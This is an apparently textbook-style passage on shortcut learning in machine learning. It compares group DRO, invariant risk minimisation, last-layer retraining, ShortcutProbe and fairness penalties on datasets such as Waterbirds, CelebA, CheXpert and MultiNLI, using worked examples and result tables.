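Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test a training objective of this kind, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). It minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model doesn't use them.

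Earlier algorithms picked out the worst group at each step, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss, ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q·ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
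3. Update the model using the gradient of ℓ multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and the examples drawn from them have losses of 0.1 and 2. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.28 and 0.72, so the second group has more influence on the model. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as signs of a contradiction. The researchers tried standard training and group DRO, each with the usual settings, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and with training cut short. The table gives worst-group accuracy at test time, in per cent.

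| Settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, standard | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to classify at least 99% of each group's training examples correctly, partly by memorising the exceptions. The training loss was then close to zero in every group, so minimising the average loss also minimised the worst group's loss, and the two objectives no longer conflicted.

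A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting everything, so it has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, standard training sacrificed accuracy on the exceptions, getting only 35.7% of the worst group right even on the training data. Group DRO got 97.5% right. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

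These results support part of Dai and Xiao's argument, because group DRO worked best when the model could not satisfy both objectives. But the shortcut also has to define the groups. Regularisation without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

Small groups overfit more than large ones, even with a strong penalty. On Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

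After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, with average accuracy 1.4 to 3.5 points below that of standard training. Drawing training examples equally from each group gave 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%. Most of the improvement on the two image datasets therefore came from balancing the groups, but on MultiNLI this did slightly worse than standard training. The improvement on CelebA may also partly reflect tuning, since standard training scored only 47.8% there, far below what Puli and colleagues later got from it.

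### When the groups are hospitals

A developer often knows which hospital an image came from but not which images are exceptions to the shortcut. Requiring good results at every hospital is weaker than requiring them on the exceptions, because a shortcut can work at all the hospitals in the training data. On Coloured MNIST, for example, the colour rule's lowest accuracy across the two parts of the training data is 80%, compared with 75% for the digit rule.

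Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced Coloured MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to illustrate a different approach. They use *environment* to mean data collected under one set of conditions. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, minimising the worst environment's loss leads to a solution that minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses could also produce. If the shortcut lowers the loss in every environment, changing the weights won't remove it.

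*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) instead rejects features whose relation to the label changes between environments. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, it solves

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately.

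For a model that sees only colour, cross-entropy is lowest when the size of the output is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. No single colour classifier is best in both, so the condition excludes colour. For a model that sees only the digit, the best size is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments, so the condition allows the digit even though it is less accurate than colour.

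The condition is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore replaces the classifier with a single number fixed at w = 1 and minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

IRM's penalty is large if slightly scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. On Coloured MNIST, standard training averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM averaged 70.8% in training, about 17 points lower, and 66.9% in testing, about 50 points higher. These results were close to the 73.5% and 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale images.

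In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues proposed an alternative called *risk extrapolation*, which adds β times the variance of the environments' losses to the average loss. If the loss is the error rate, the colour rule on Coloured MNIST has losses of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two environments, so its average is 0.15 and its variance is 0.0025. The digit rule has a loss of 0.25 in both environments, so its variance is zero. The digit rule has the lower total when β is above 40.

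However, equal losses don't guarantee a stable relation. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, the outcome Y is a core feature X₁ plus noise, and the variance of the noise is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The shortcut X₂ is Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Using X₁ as the prediction gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while using X₂ gives an error of 1 in both environments. X₂ therefore scores better than X₁ under risk extrapolation, whatever the value of β.

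IRM can distinguish them because the best coefficient for X₁ is 1 in both environments, while the best coefficient for X₂ alone is 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. With little data, though, a difference that small would be easy to miss.

### Too few hospitals, too many marks

Several shortcuts can look stable together even if none is stable alone. For example, two marks on an X-ray might each point to "sick" or "healthy". The first is right 90% of the time at hospital A and 80% at hospital B, and the second is right 80% of the time at A and 90% at B. Half the patients are sick, and the marks are independent once the label is known. A model can count how many marks point to "sick". At either hospital, the patient is sick 97% of the time if both marks do and 50% of the time if only one does.

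The count passes IRM's test perfectly, and a rule based on it is right 85% of the time at both hospitals, as often as the lesion rule. At a third hospital, where the marks are unrelated to the diagnosis, the count rule would be no better than guessing.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear models. The data contain core features and d_e unstable features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. With more than d_e environments, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the core features. With d_e or fewer environments, its solution also uses the unstable features, and some predictors that use only unstable features achieve a lower training loss than the best core predictor. Hospital X-ray datasets probably fall into the second case, since the images contain many hospital-specific marks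 and usually come from only a few hospitals.

The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and almost always agrees with the best core predictor on the training distribution. It uses core features on inputs that resemble the training data but behaves like a model trained in the standard way on almost all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses there, accuracy drops to nearly zero. The penalty can't prevent this because it only measures behaviour on training data. Risk extrapolation and other variants have the same weaknesses.

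IRM has also failed on simple data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, and shows that the invariant predictor that does best in the training environments can still do badly in new ones. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on another set of coloured digits, with two ways of dividing the data into environments, and IRM did no better than standard training with either. Each label in this dataset had two colours. If no two labels shared a colour, colour predicted the label perfectly in every environment, so IRM did not penalise a model for using it.

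Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, ran a broader test in 2020. Their benchmark, DomainBed, combines seven image datasets, each with several environments. When they tuned all the methods the same way, none beat standard training by more than about one percentage point on average.

One possible reason is that accuracy and invariance are difficult to balance. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), Yongqiang Chen and colleagues argue that the gradients of the two objectives often conflict, and that adding the objectives with fixed weights can miss the best compromises. Their method treats the training loss and the invariance penalties as separate objectives and adjusts their weights during training, aiming for a point on the Pareto front that strongly favours invariance.

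The preference for invariance is essential because reaching the Pareto front does not remove a shortcut on its own. On Coloured MNIST, the classifier that is most accurate on the training data uses colour, and it is on the front because any change that made it more invariant would make it less accurate.

### Finding exceptions without group labels

Labelling the shortcut in every training image is expensive, and impossible if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Just Train Twice, one of the methods in Puli and colleagues' comparison, avoids this by training a first network briefly, then training a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network mostly learned the shortcut, most of those examples will be ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The method usually still needs group labels in the validation data to choose how long to train the first network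 and how much extra weight to use.

*Last-layer retraining* takes an ordinary trained network, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It can work only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest they often have.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) combines last-layer retraining with a search for the shortcut. The layers before the last one turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each class, ShortcutProbe collects held-out images that the network correctly assigns to the class and images that it wrongly assigns to it. It treats whatever the embeddings of the two sets share as a suspected shortcut, because it appears in images of different classes and leads to the same answer.

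To find this shared part, the method looks for a few directions in embedding space. The part of each embedding along those directions should be enough for the final layer to give the same answer for both sets. The method then retrains the final layer to reduce the ratio L_full/L_shortcut, where L_full is the loss on complete embeddings and L_shortcut is the loss on the suspected shortcut alone. This trains the layer to classify the images correctly from complete embeddings but not from the suspected shortcut alone.

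However, a misclassified image can resemble the class it was mistaken for in ways that have nothing to do with a shortcut. For example, a landbird with a long bill might look like a waterbird, and the method could then suppress a feature of the bird itself. Zheng and colleagues also found that the method improved worst-group accuracy even when they chose the directions at random, so the improvement doesn't prove that the method found the right shortcut.

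They compared the methods on five datasets, using no group labels for training or for choosing settings. CheXpert contains chest X-rays labelled by whether they show a medical finding, and its groups combine this label with race and gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three runs. The fourth method, AFR, is a version of last-layer retraining that gives more weight to examples the first network handled badly.

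| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 40.6 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| AFR | 88.7 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 66.6 | 74.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 79.9 |

ShortcutProbe came first on all five datasets, but its lead on Waterbirds is well within the variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues ran ordinary last-layer retraining with class labels instead of the group labels it was designed for, so the table may understate its performance. Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on CelebA, as it did in Puli and colleagues' comparison when group labels were unavailable.

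On CheXpert, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0% but lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 79.0%. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade, since a classifier that is wrong for 78% of one group of patients is of little use to those patients.

The same paper includes a test on NICO, a collection of animal pictures whose test images show settings absent from training. Average accuracy was 75.9% with standard training, 74.3% with risk extrapolation, 77.6% with group DRO and 90.5% with ShortcutProbe. Requiring similar or good results in the known settings therefore did little or nothing to improve accuracy in new ones.

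### When another shortcut takes over

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs can contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against a city or country background and beside a city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both disagree with it in only 0.25% of the images.

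The researchers ran group DRO with labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell below its accuracy on the training mix when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer.

| Labels available | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
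| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO reduced the model's reliance on it but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by the other. With labels for both, it reduced the drops caused by each shortcut and by the two together, but accuracy on data with the same mix as the training set fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

The second shortcut, the object, survives when the groups are defined only by label and background, because the object still agrees with the label for 95% of the images in every group. A rule that follows the object therefore has a worst-group accuracy of 95%, so optimizing for the worst group does little to remove this shortcut. If the groups are also defined by object, the same rule has zero accuracy in the groups where the object and label disagree.

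Just Train Twice has a related problem, because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers matched the background for 82.6% of the validation images and the object for 60.6%, so its mistakes were mostly exceptions to the background shortcut. Giving those images more weight reduced the accuracy drop from a wrong background to 8.1 points but raised the drop from a wrong object to 13.3. After two passes, the network relied on both shortcuts about equally. Stopping the first stage there had the opposite effect, with drops of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

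Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that they had not planted. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised their accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This difference amounts to only three pictures, because the validation set has 50 per class. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

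The paper's own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing what the shortcuts are but not labelling them in each image. It creates altered copies of the training images, with one kind of alteration for each shortcut, and trains a separate final layer on each kind. Another classifier then decides how much weight each layer gets for a new image. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both together.

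Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, looked for the same problem in transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image models. They trained on images in which the background, a watermark or both could serve as shortcuts. Models trained with the background shortcut did worst when the backgrounds changed. Watermarks did less harm, and performance with both shortcuts fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely more on a strong one, but this experiment did not test the effect of removing a shortcut.

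MiMu, a method from Zhao and colleagues, does not require knowing what the shortcuts are. It first trains a model with an extra penalty on confident mistakes, because models that use shortcuts are often overconfident. It then trains a second model to learn from the first, while randomly hiding parts of the second model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word or image patch contributes. This stops the second model from depending on one fixed region. Zhao and colleagues report better results on text and image data that differ from the training data, without a loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

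### Adding a second hospital

Merging data from several hospitals to get a model that works at all of them can create a shortcut that no single hospital's data had. Compton and colleagues tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. For each label, they trained one network on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital and a second one. They then tested both networks on X-rays from both hospitals, split into four groups by hospital and diagnosis.

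Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. With the total number of images held constant, it lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons. The drop tended to be larger when the disease was rarer at the second hospital than at the first.

A rarer disease could also lower accuracy without any shortcut, because the network might call fewer patients sick at both hospitals. But in 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis matched what their hospital would suggest and fell for the others, which points to a shortcut. The networks could easily have used information about the hospital, since a separate network could tell one pair of hospitals from the other with 99.6% accuracy from an 8 by 8 pixel square at the centre of the image.

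Extra data almost always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see on an X-ray, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network benefits more from using the hospital as a clue when the signs of disease are difficult to detect.

These networks had no objective that required good results in every group. Compton and colleagues used standard training and chose the final version of each network by a score that ignored the hospital. They did try to remove the correlation by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer, until the disease was equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding data had hurt, but in 14 of the 47 cases, a network trained on one hospital alone was still better.

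Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the extra data had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Equal prevalence doesn't always break the link between hospital and disease, because the two can still be related among images that look alike, particularly when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the networks trained to detect it encoded the hospital less accurately than the other networks did.

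## Does penalising dependence on gender, race or site remove shortcuts?

A developer can penalise a model when its answers vary with an attribute such as gender, race or hospital. Balancing the data and optimising for the worst group instead change how much each training example counts. Dai and Xiao assume such a penalty in their example of a sentiment classifier trained to be independent of gender. The developer has to know which attribute to suspect and usually has to record it for every training example, but the finished model doesn't need the attribute as an input.

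### Four kinds of penalty

The most direct penalty is a term in the loss that measures the distance between the distributions of the model's outputs, or of its internal features, for two groups such as women and men. A common distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a large family. With a rich enough family, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

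A second method adds an *adversary*, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the network's internal features. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the loss as L_label − λ·L_attribute, where L_attribute is the adversary's loss. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower L_attribute, and adjusts the layers that supply its input to raise it. In practice, a step reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches those layers.

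The third method uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ only in the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) adds λ·|g(x) − g(x′)| to the loss, where g(x) is the model's log odds for a comment x, and x′ is the same comment with, for example, "gay" replaced by "straight". This penalises the effect that Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured by swapping names.

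In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed an attribution penalty, which acts on parts of the input. Someone marks the pixels that should not matter, and the loss increases if small changes to those pixels would change the model's answer. This could work for a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. It is less suitable for a patient's sex, which affects the whole chest, or for the hospital, which Zech and colleagues could identify from most regions of an image.

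### One training step

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine an MMD penalty with weights on the examples. For input xᵢ, label yᵢ and attribute vᵢ, they minimise

Σᵢ uᵢ·ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α·MMD², where uᵢ = P(yᵢ)·P(vᵢ) / P(yᵢ, vᵢ).

The MMD measures how much the network's internal features differ between the two values of the attribute. It uses the same weights, which make the data resemble a population in which the label and the attribute are unrelated.

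Suppose a model takes one step on a batch of X-rays from 9 women and 1 man with pneumonia, and 1 woman and 9 men without it. The model's score is f = a·c + b·v, where the weights a and b both start at 0.5. The core feature c is +1 for lungs with signs of pneumonia and −1 for clear lungs, and it always matches the diagnosis. The shortcut v is +1 for women and −1 for men.

1. Half of the patients are women and half have pneumonia, so a woman with pneumonia gets the weight 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, and the woman without it gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. All four groups now have the same total weight.
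2. The margin is a + b = 1 for the 18 ordinary patients and a − b = 0 for the two exceptions. Without the weights, the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −0.29 for a and −0.19 for b, so a step would raise both. With the weights it is −0.38 for a and +0.12 for b, so the step lowers b.
3. In the weighted data, the average score is b for women and −b for men. A simple version of the MMD that compares only these averages gives a penalty of (2b)² = 4b². Its gradient is 8b = 4 for b and zero for a. With α = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.4 to the gradient for b.
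4. With a step size of 0.5, a rises to 0.69 and b falls to 0.24.

The table compares this with other ways of taking the same step.

| Training | Core weight (a) | Sex weight (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Example weights only | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Example weights and penalty | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Penalty for demographic parity, no example weights | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Penalty for equalised odds, no example weights | 0.65 | 0.20 |

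The demographic parity penalty compares all women with all men. Since 90% of the women have pneumonia, their average score is 0.8a + b, and the men's is the negative of that. The model can reduce the penalty by using the lungs less. It can also bring the penalty to zero by setting b to −0.8a, so that female sex counts as evidence against pneumonia and cancels the real difference in disease rates.

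The equalised odds penalty compares women with men who have the same diagnosis. Their scores differ by 2b, so the penalty doesn't affect a.

### Which criterion fits which data

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, explain when this result holds in general. They consider *anti-causal* tasks, in which the label causes the input. Pneumonia, for example, causes the shadows on an X-ray. The patient's sex also affects the image but does not cause pneumonia, and sex and pneumonia are correlated only because of how patients entered the dataset. They then ask what happens if only this correlation changes.

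Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the women with pneumonia and 45% of the men. If 90% of the pneumonia patients are women, it misses 9% of all cases. If only 10% are women, it misses 41%. A classifier that misses 20% of each sex misses 20% in both populations. This is the idea behind their first proof: if the distribution of scores is the same for both sexes among patients with the same label, the average loss can't depend on the mix of sexes. (This is equalised odds applied to the whole distribution of scores.)

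Equalised odds doesn't ensure that this stable loss is low, because a classifier that calls everyone healthy satisfies it. But Makar and D'Amour prove that the best classifier among those with a stable loss also satisfies equalised odds. Equalised odds can therefore conflict with accuracy on the training distribution without conflicting with the best accuracy a model can maintain when the correlation changes.

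If pneumonia is more common among women in some population, an accurate classifier gives women higher scores on average, which demographic parity generally rules out. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, so penalising departures from demographic parity between the hospitals would push a classifier to flag the same share of patients at both.

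Demographic parity is the right criterion for some other data. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a model *counterfactually invariant* if its prediction would stay the same if only the attribute were different. Nobody can observe the same patient with a different sex, so they derived conditions that such a model must satisfy in ordinary data.

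| How the data arise | Example | What an invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text or image | A film's star rating influences the words of the review | Equalised odds |
| The text causes the label, and a common cause links the label to the attribute | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and book buyers both write happier reviews and vote "helpful" more often | Demographic parity |
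| The text causes the label, and the choice of examples links the label to the attribute | A website keeps mostly happy reviews that readers found helpful and unhappy ones that they didn't | Equalised odds, if the attribute has no other bearing on the label |

This supplies some of the knowledge missing from Hardt and colleagues' two lending examples. Equalised odds removes a dependence on the group when the useful feature reflects the outcome, but creates one when the feature determines the outcome, as income does.

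Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In one task, the label was the product's category and the attribute was the review's sentiment. The category influences the text, so equalised odds should be the suitable penalty. They swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The equalised odds penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swap, but the demographic parity penalty made them more sensitive than they were without a penalty.

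In the other task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful, and demographic parity was the better criterion, as the theory predicts. Sentiment agreed with the label in 30% of the training examples. On test data where the two agreed 80% of the time, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the right penalty did much better on that data, but were somewhat less accurate when the agreement stayed at 30%.

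On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word, the equalised odds penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced average accuracy. The demographic parity penalty brought no improvement. When the equalised odds penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every example, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

Even the right criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can satisfy it on average over a dataset and still change its answer on individual examples when the attribute changes.

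### Sex as a shortcut in chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested their method on CheXpert by leaving out many of the women without pneumonia, so that most of the women in the training data had the disease and most of the men didn't. They compared the AUC, averaged over five runs, on a test set with the same mix and on one where sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

| Training | Same mix | Sex and pneumonia unrelated |
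|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Example weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Example weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Penalty for demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for equalised odds | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Standard training varied a lot between runs, so the network with weights only is the better baseline. Adding the penalty raised its AUC by 0.06 when the correlation disappeared and lowered it by 0.01 when the correlation remained. The demographic parity penalty reduced the AUC much more on the original mix and gave a lower score on the new one. So of these two penalties, the one that conflicted more with accuracy was less useful against the shortcut.

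On a version of Waterbirds, the weighted penalty again did best when the test backgrounds differed most from the training backgrounds. It also helped when birds and backgrounds were unrelated in training, so there was no shortcut to remove. For linear models, Makar and colleagues explain this using Δ, the average change in the input when the attribute changes. If the penalty keeps the MMD below τ, the part of the model's weights that points along Δ can't be longer than τ/‖Δ‖. This limit is tightest for attributes that change the input most, such as a background that fills the frame, and it leaves fewer irrelevant patterns for the model to fit.

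A network can also overfit the penalty, so that its features look independent of sex on the training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore measured the MMD on held-out data, discarded every hyperparameter setting where it was significantly above zero, and chose the most accurate of the rest. This requires attribute labels for the held-out images but, unlike the tuning in Pezeshki and colleagues' Coloured MNIST comparison, it doesn't require images from the new environment.

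Equalised odds should have worked as well as the weighted penalty, since both fit the causal structure. Makar and D'Amour trace the difference to batch size. They used batches of 64 images in a similar experiment, where 30% of the patients had pneumonia and 10% of those were men. An average batch would contain about two men with pneumonia, too few to compare reliably with the women. The weighted penalty compares all the men with all the women, which gives a steadier estimate unless a few examples get very large weights.

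Makar and D'Amour also tested their networks on six mixes, ranging from one that reversed the relation between sex and pneumonia to one that made it slightly stronger than in training. The networks that came closest to equalised odds had the most stable loss across these mixes. A demographic parity penalty made a network rely on sex in the opposite direction, as in the worked example. This network had a smaller demographic parity gap than the one with the weighted penalty, but its loss was less stable.

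### Hidden traces of the attribute

Adversarial training can appear to remove demographic information from a model when it hasn't. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained text classifiers on tweets, along with an adversary trained to predict the race, gender or age of each tweet's author from the classifier's internal features. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance on held-out tweets, but a new classifier trained on the same features recovered the attribute with much higher accuracy. The first adversary had probably failed to adapt as training changed the features to defeat it.

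Müller and Berens measured this for several methods in February 2026. In their CheXpert experiment, networks were trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. Most of the networks reduced each X-ray to four numbers, two for predicting the diagnosis and two for predicting sex. The penalties discouraged any statistical dependence between the two pairs. One penalty used *distance correlation*, which is zero only if the pairs are independent, and another used an estimate of their *mutual information*, which is how much one pair reveals about the other. Rebalancing meant repeating images of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis.

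The table shows the AUC for the diagnosis on two test sets and how accurately a simple classifier could recover sex from the diagnostic features. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | AUC, sex unrelated to diagnosis | AUC, relation reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
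| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% |

Penalising distance correlation did little on its own but was among the best methods after rebalancing. In the original data, the penalty conflicted with the main task, because accurate predictions of sex and diagnosis can't be independent when the two go together 95% of the time. Rebalancing largely removed this conflict, and the penalty then worked, contrary to what Dai and Xiao's claim would suggest. Mutual information, however, did just as well without rebalancing, so the conflict doesn't always prevent a penalty from working.

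Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with a penalty gives the strongest results. On CheXpert, the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01, which is well within the variation between runs. The evidence for combining them is stronger on their retinal scans, to which they had added an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. When they reversed the relation between noise and diagnosis, the AUC was 0.74 with standard training, 0.90 with rebalancing alone and 0.98 with rebalancing and a distance-correlation penalty.

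The network trained on rebalanced retinal scans still encoded the noise pattern, which the simple classifier recovered with 80% accuracy. A network can therefore store an attribute without relying on it heavily for the diagnosis, and removing all trace of the attribute is a stricter goal than removing the shortcut.

Müller and Berens also tried an MMD penalty, which did poorly, with an AUC of 0.49 on the reversed CheXpert data. But they used it to compare the diagnostic features with the sex features, whereas Makar and colleagues compared the features of women with those of men. An MMD of zero between two sets of features doesn't mean that they are independent, because two identical copies would also have an MMD of zero. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about how well the method of Makar and colleagues works.

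### Names and identity terms

Garg and colleagues studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. Words such as "gay" appear often in toxic comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. They trained the classifiers on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim" and keeping 12 others for testing. Besides the pair penalty, they tried replacing all the training terms with one symbol and, separately, adding copies of the comments with the terms swapped.

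The first two columns of the table give the predicted probability that a harmless sentence is toxic. The other two give the average change in this probability when one identity term replaces another in short, non-toxic comments.

| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Change, training terms | Change, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.091 |
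| One symbol for all terms | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Added copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pair penalty (λ = 5) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Replacing identity terms with one symbol made the classifier treat both sentences identically, but it labelled both toxic, so the shortcut now applied to all identity terms instead of only some. With the pair penalty, the classifier labelled both sentences correctly. The penalty nearly eliminated the difference between paired sentences for the terms it covered, but reduced it by only about a sixth for new terms.

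Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But among comments that mentioned an identity group, the penalty made the classifier better at recognising harmless comments and worse at recognising toxic ones. The standard classifier recognised 83 toxic comments that the penalised one missed, and the penalised one recognised 20 that the standard one missed. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term would change the meaning. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay", for example, removes the insult. For such comments, the identity term is part of the core feature, and a penalty that treats it as a shortcut removes useful information.

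Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) assembled a large collection of online biographies to study how classifiers predict a person's occupation. Some of the gender gap in accuracy remained even after they removed first names and pronouns, because other words act as proxies for gender. Alexey Romanov and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of data to test a penalty on the correlation between the predicted probability of a person's true occupation and a numerical representation of their name. The penalty reduced both gender and race gaps with almost no loss of overall accuracy, and the classifier didn't need the names after training.

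*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) also uses biographies, but tests a method that adds no objective. The team fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals. Gender matched the occupation in 95% of the training biographies, and they reversed this relation in the test data. Models trained only to predict the occupation had a test AUC of 0.378. They then used another language model to rewrite each test biography with the gender changed, and averaged the predictions for the male and female versions. This raised the AUC to 0.945, the same as for models trained on balanced data.

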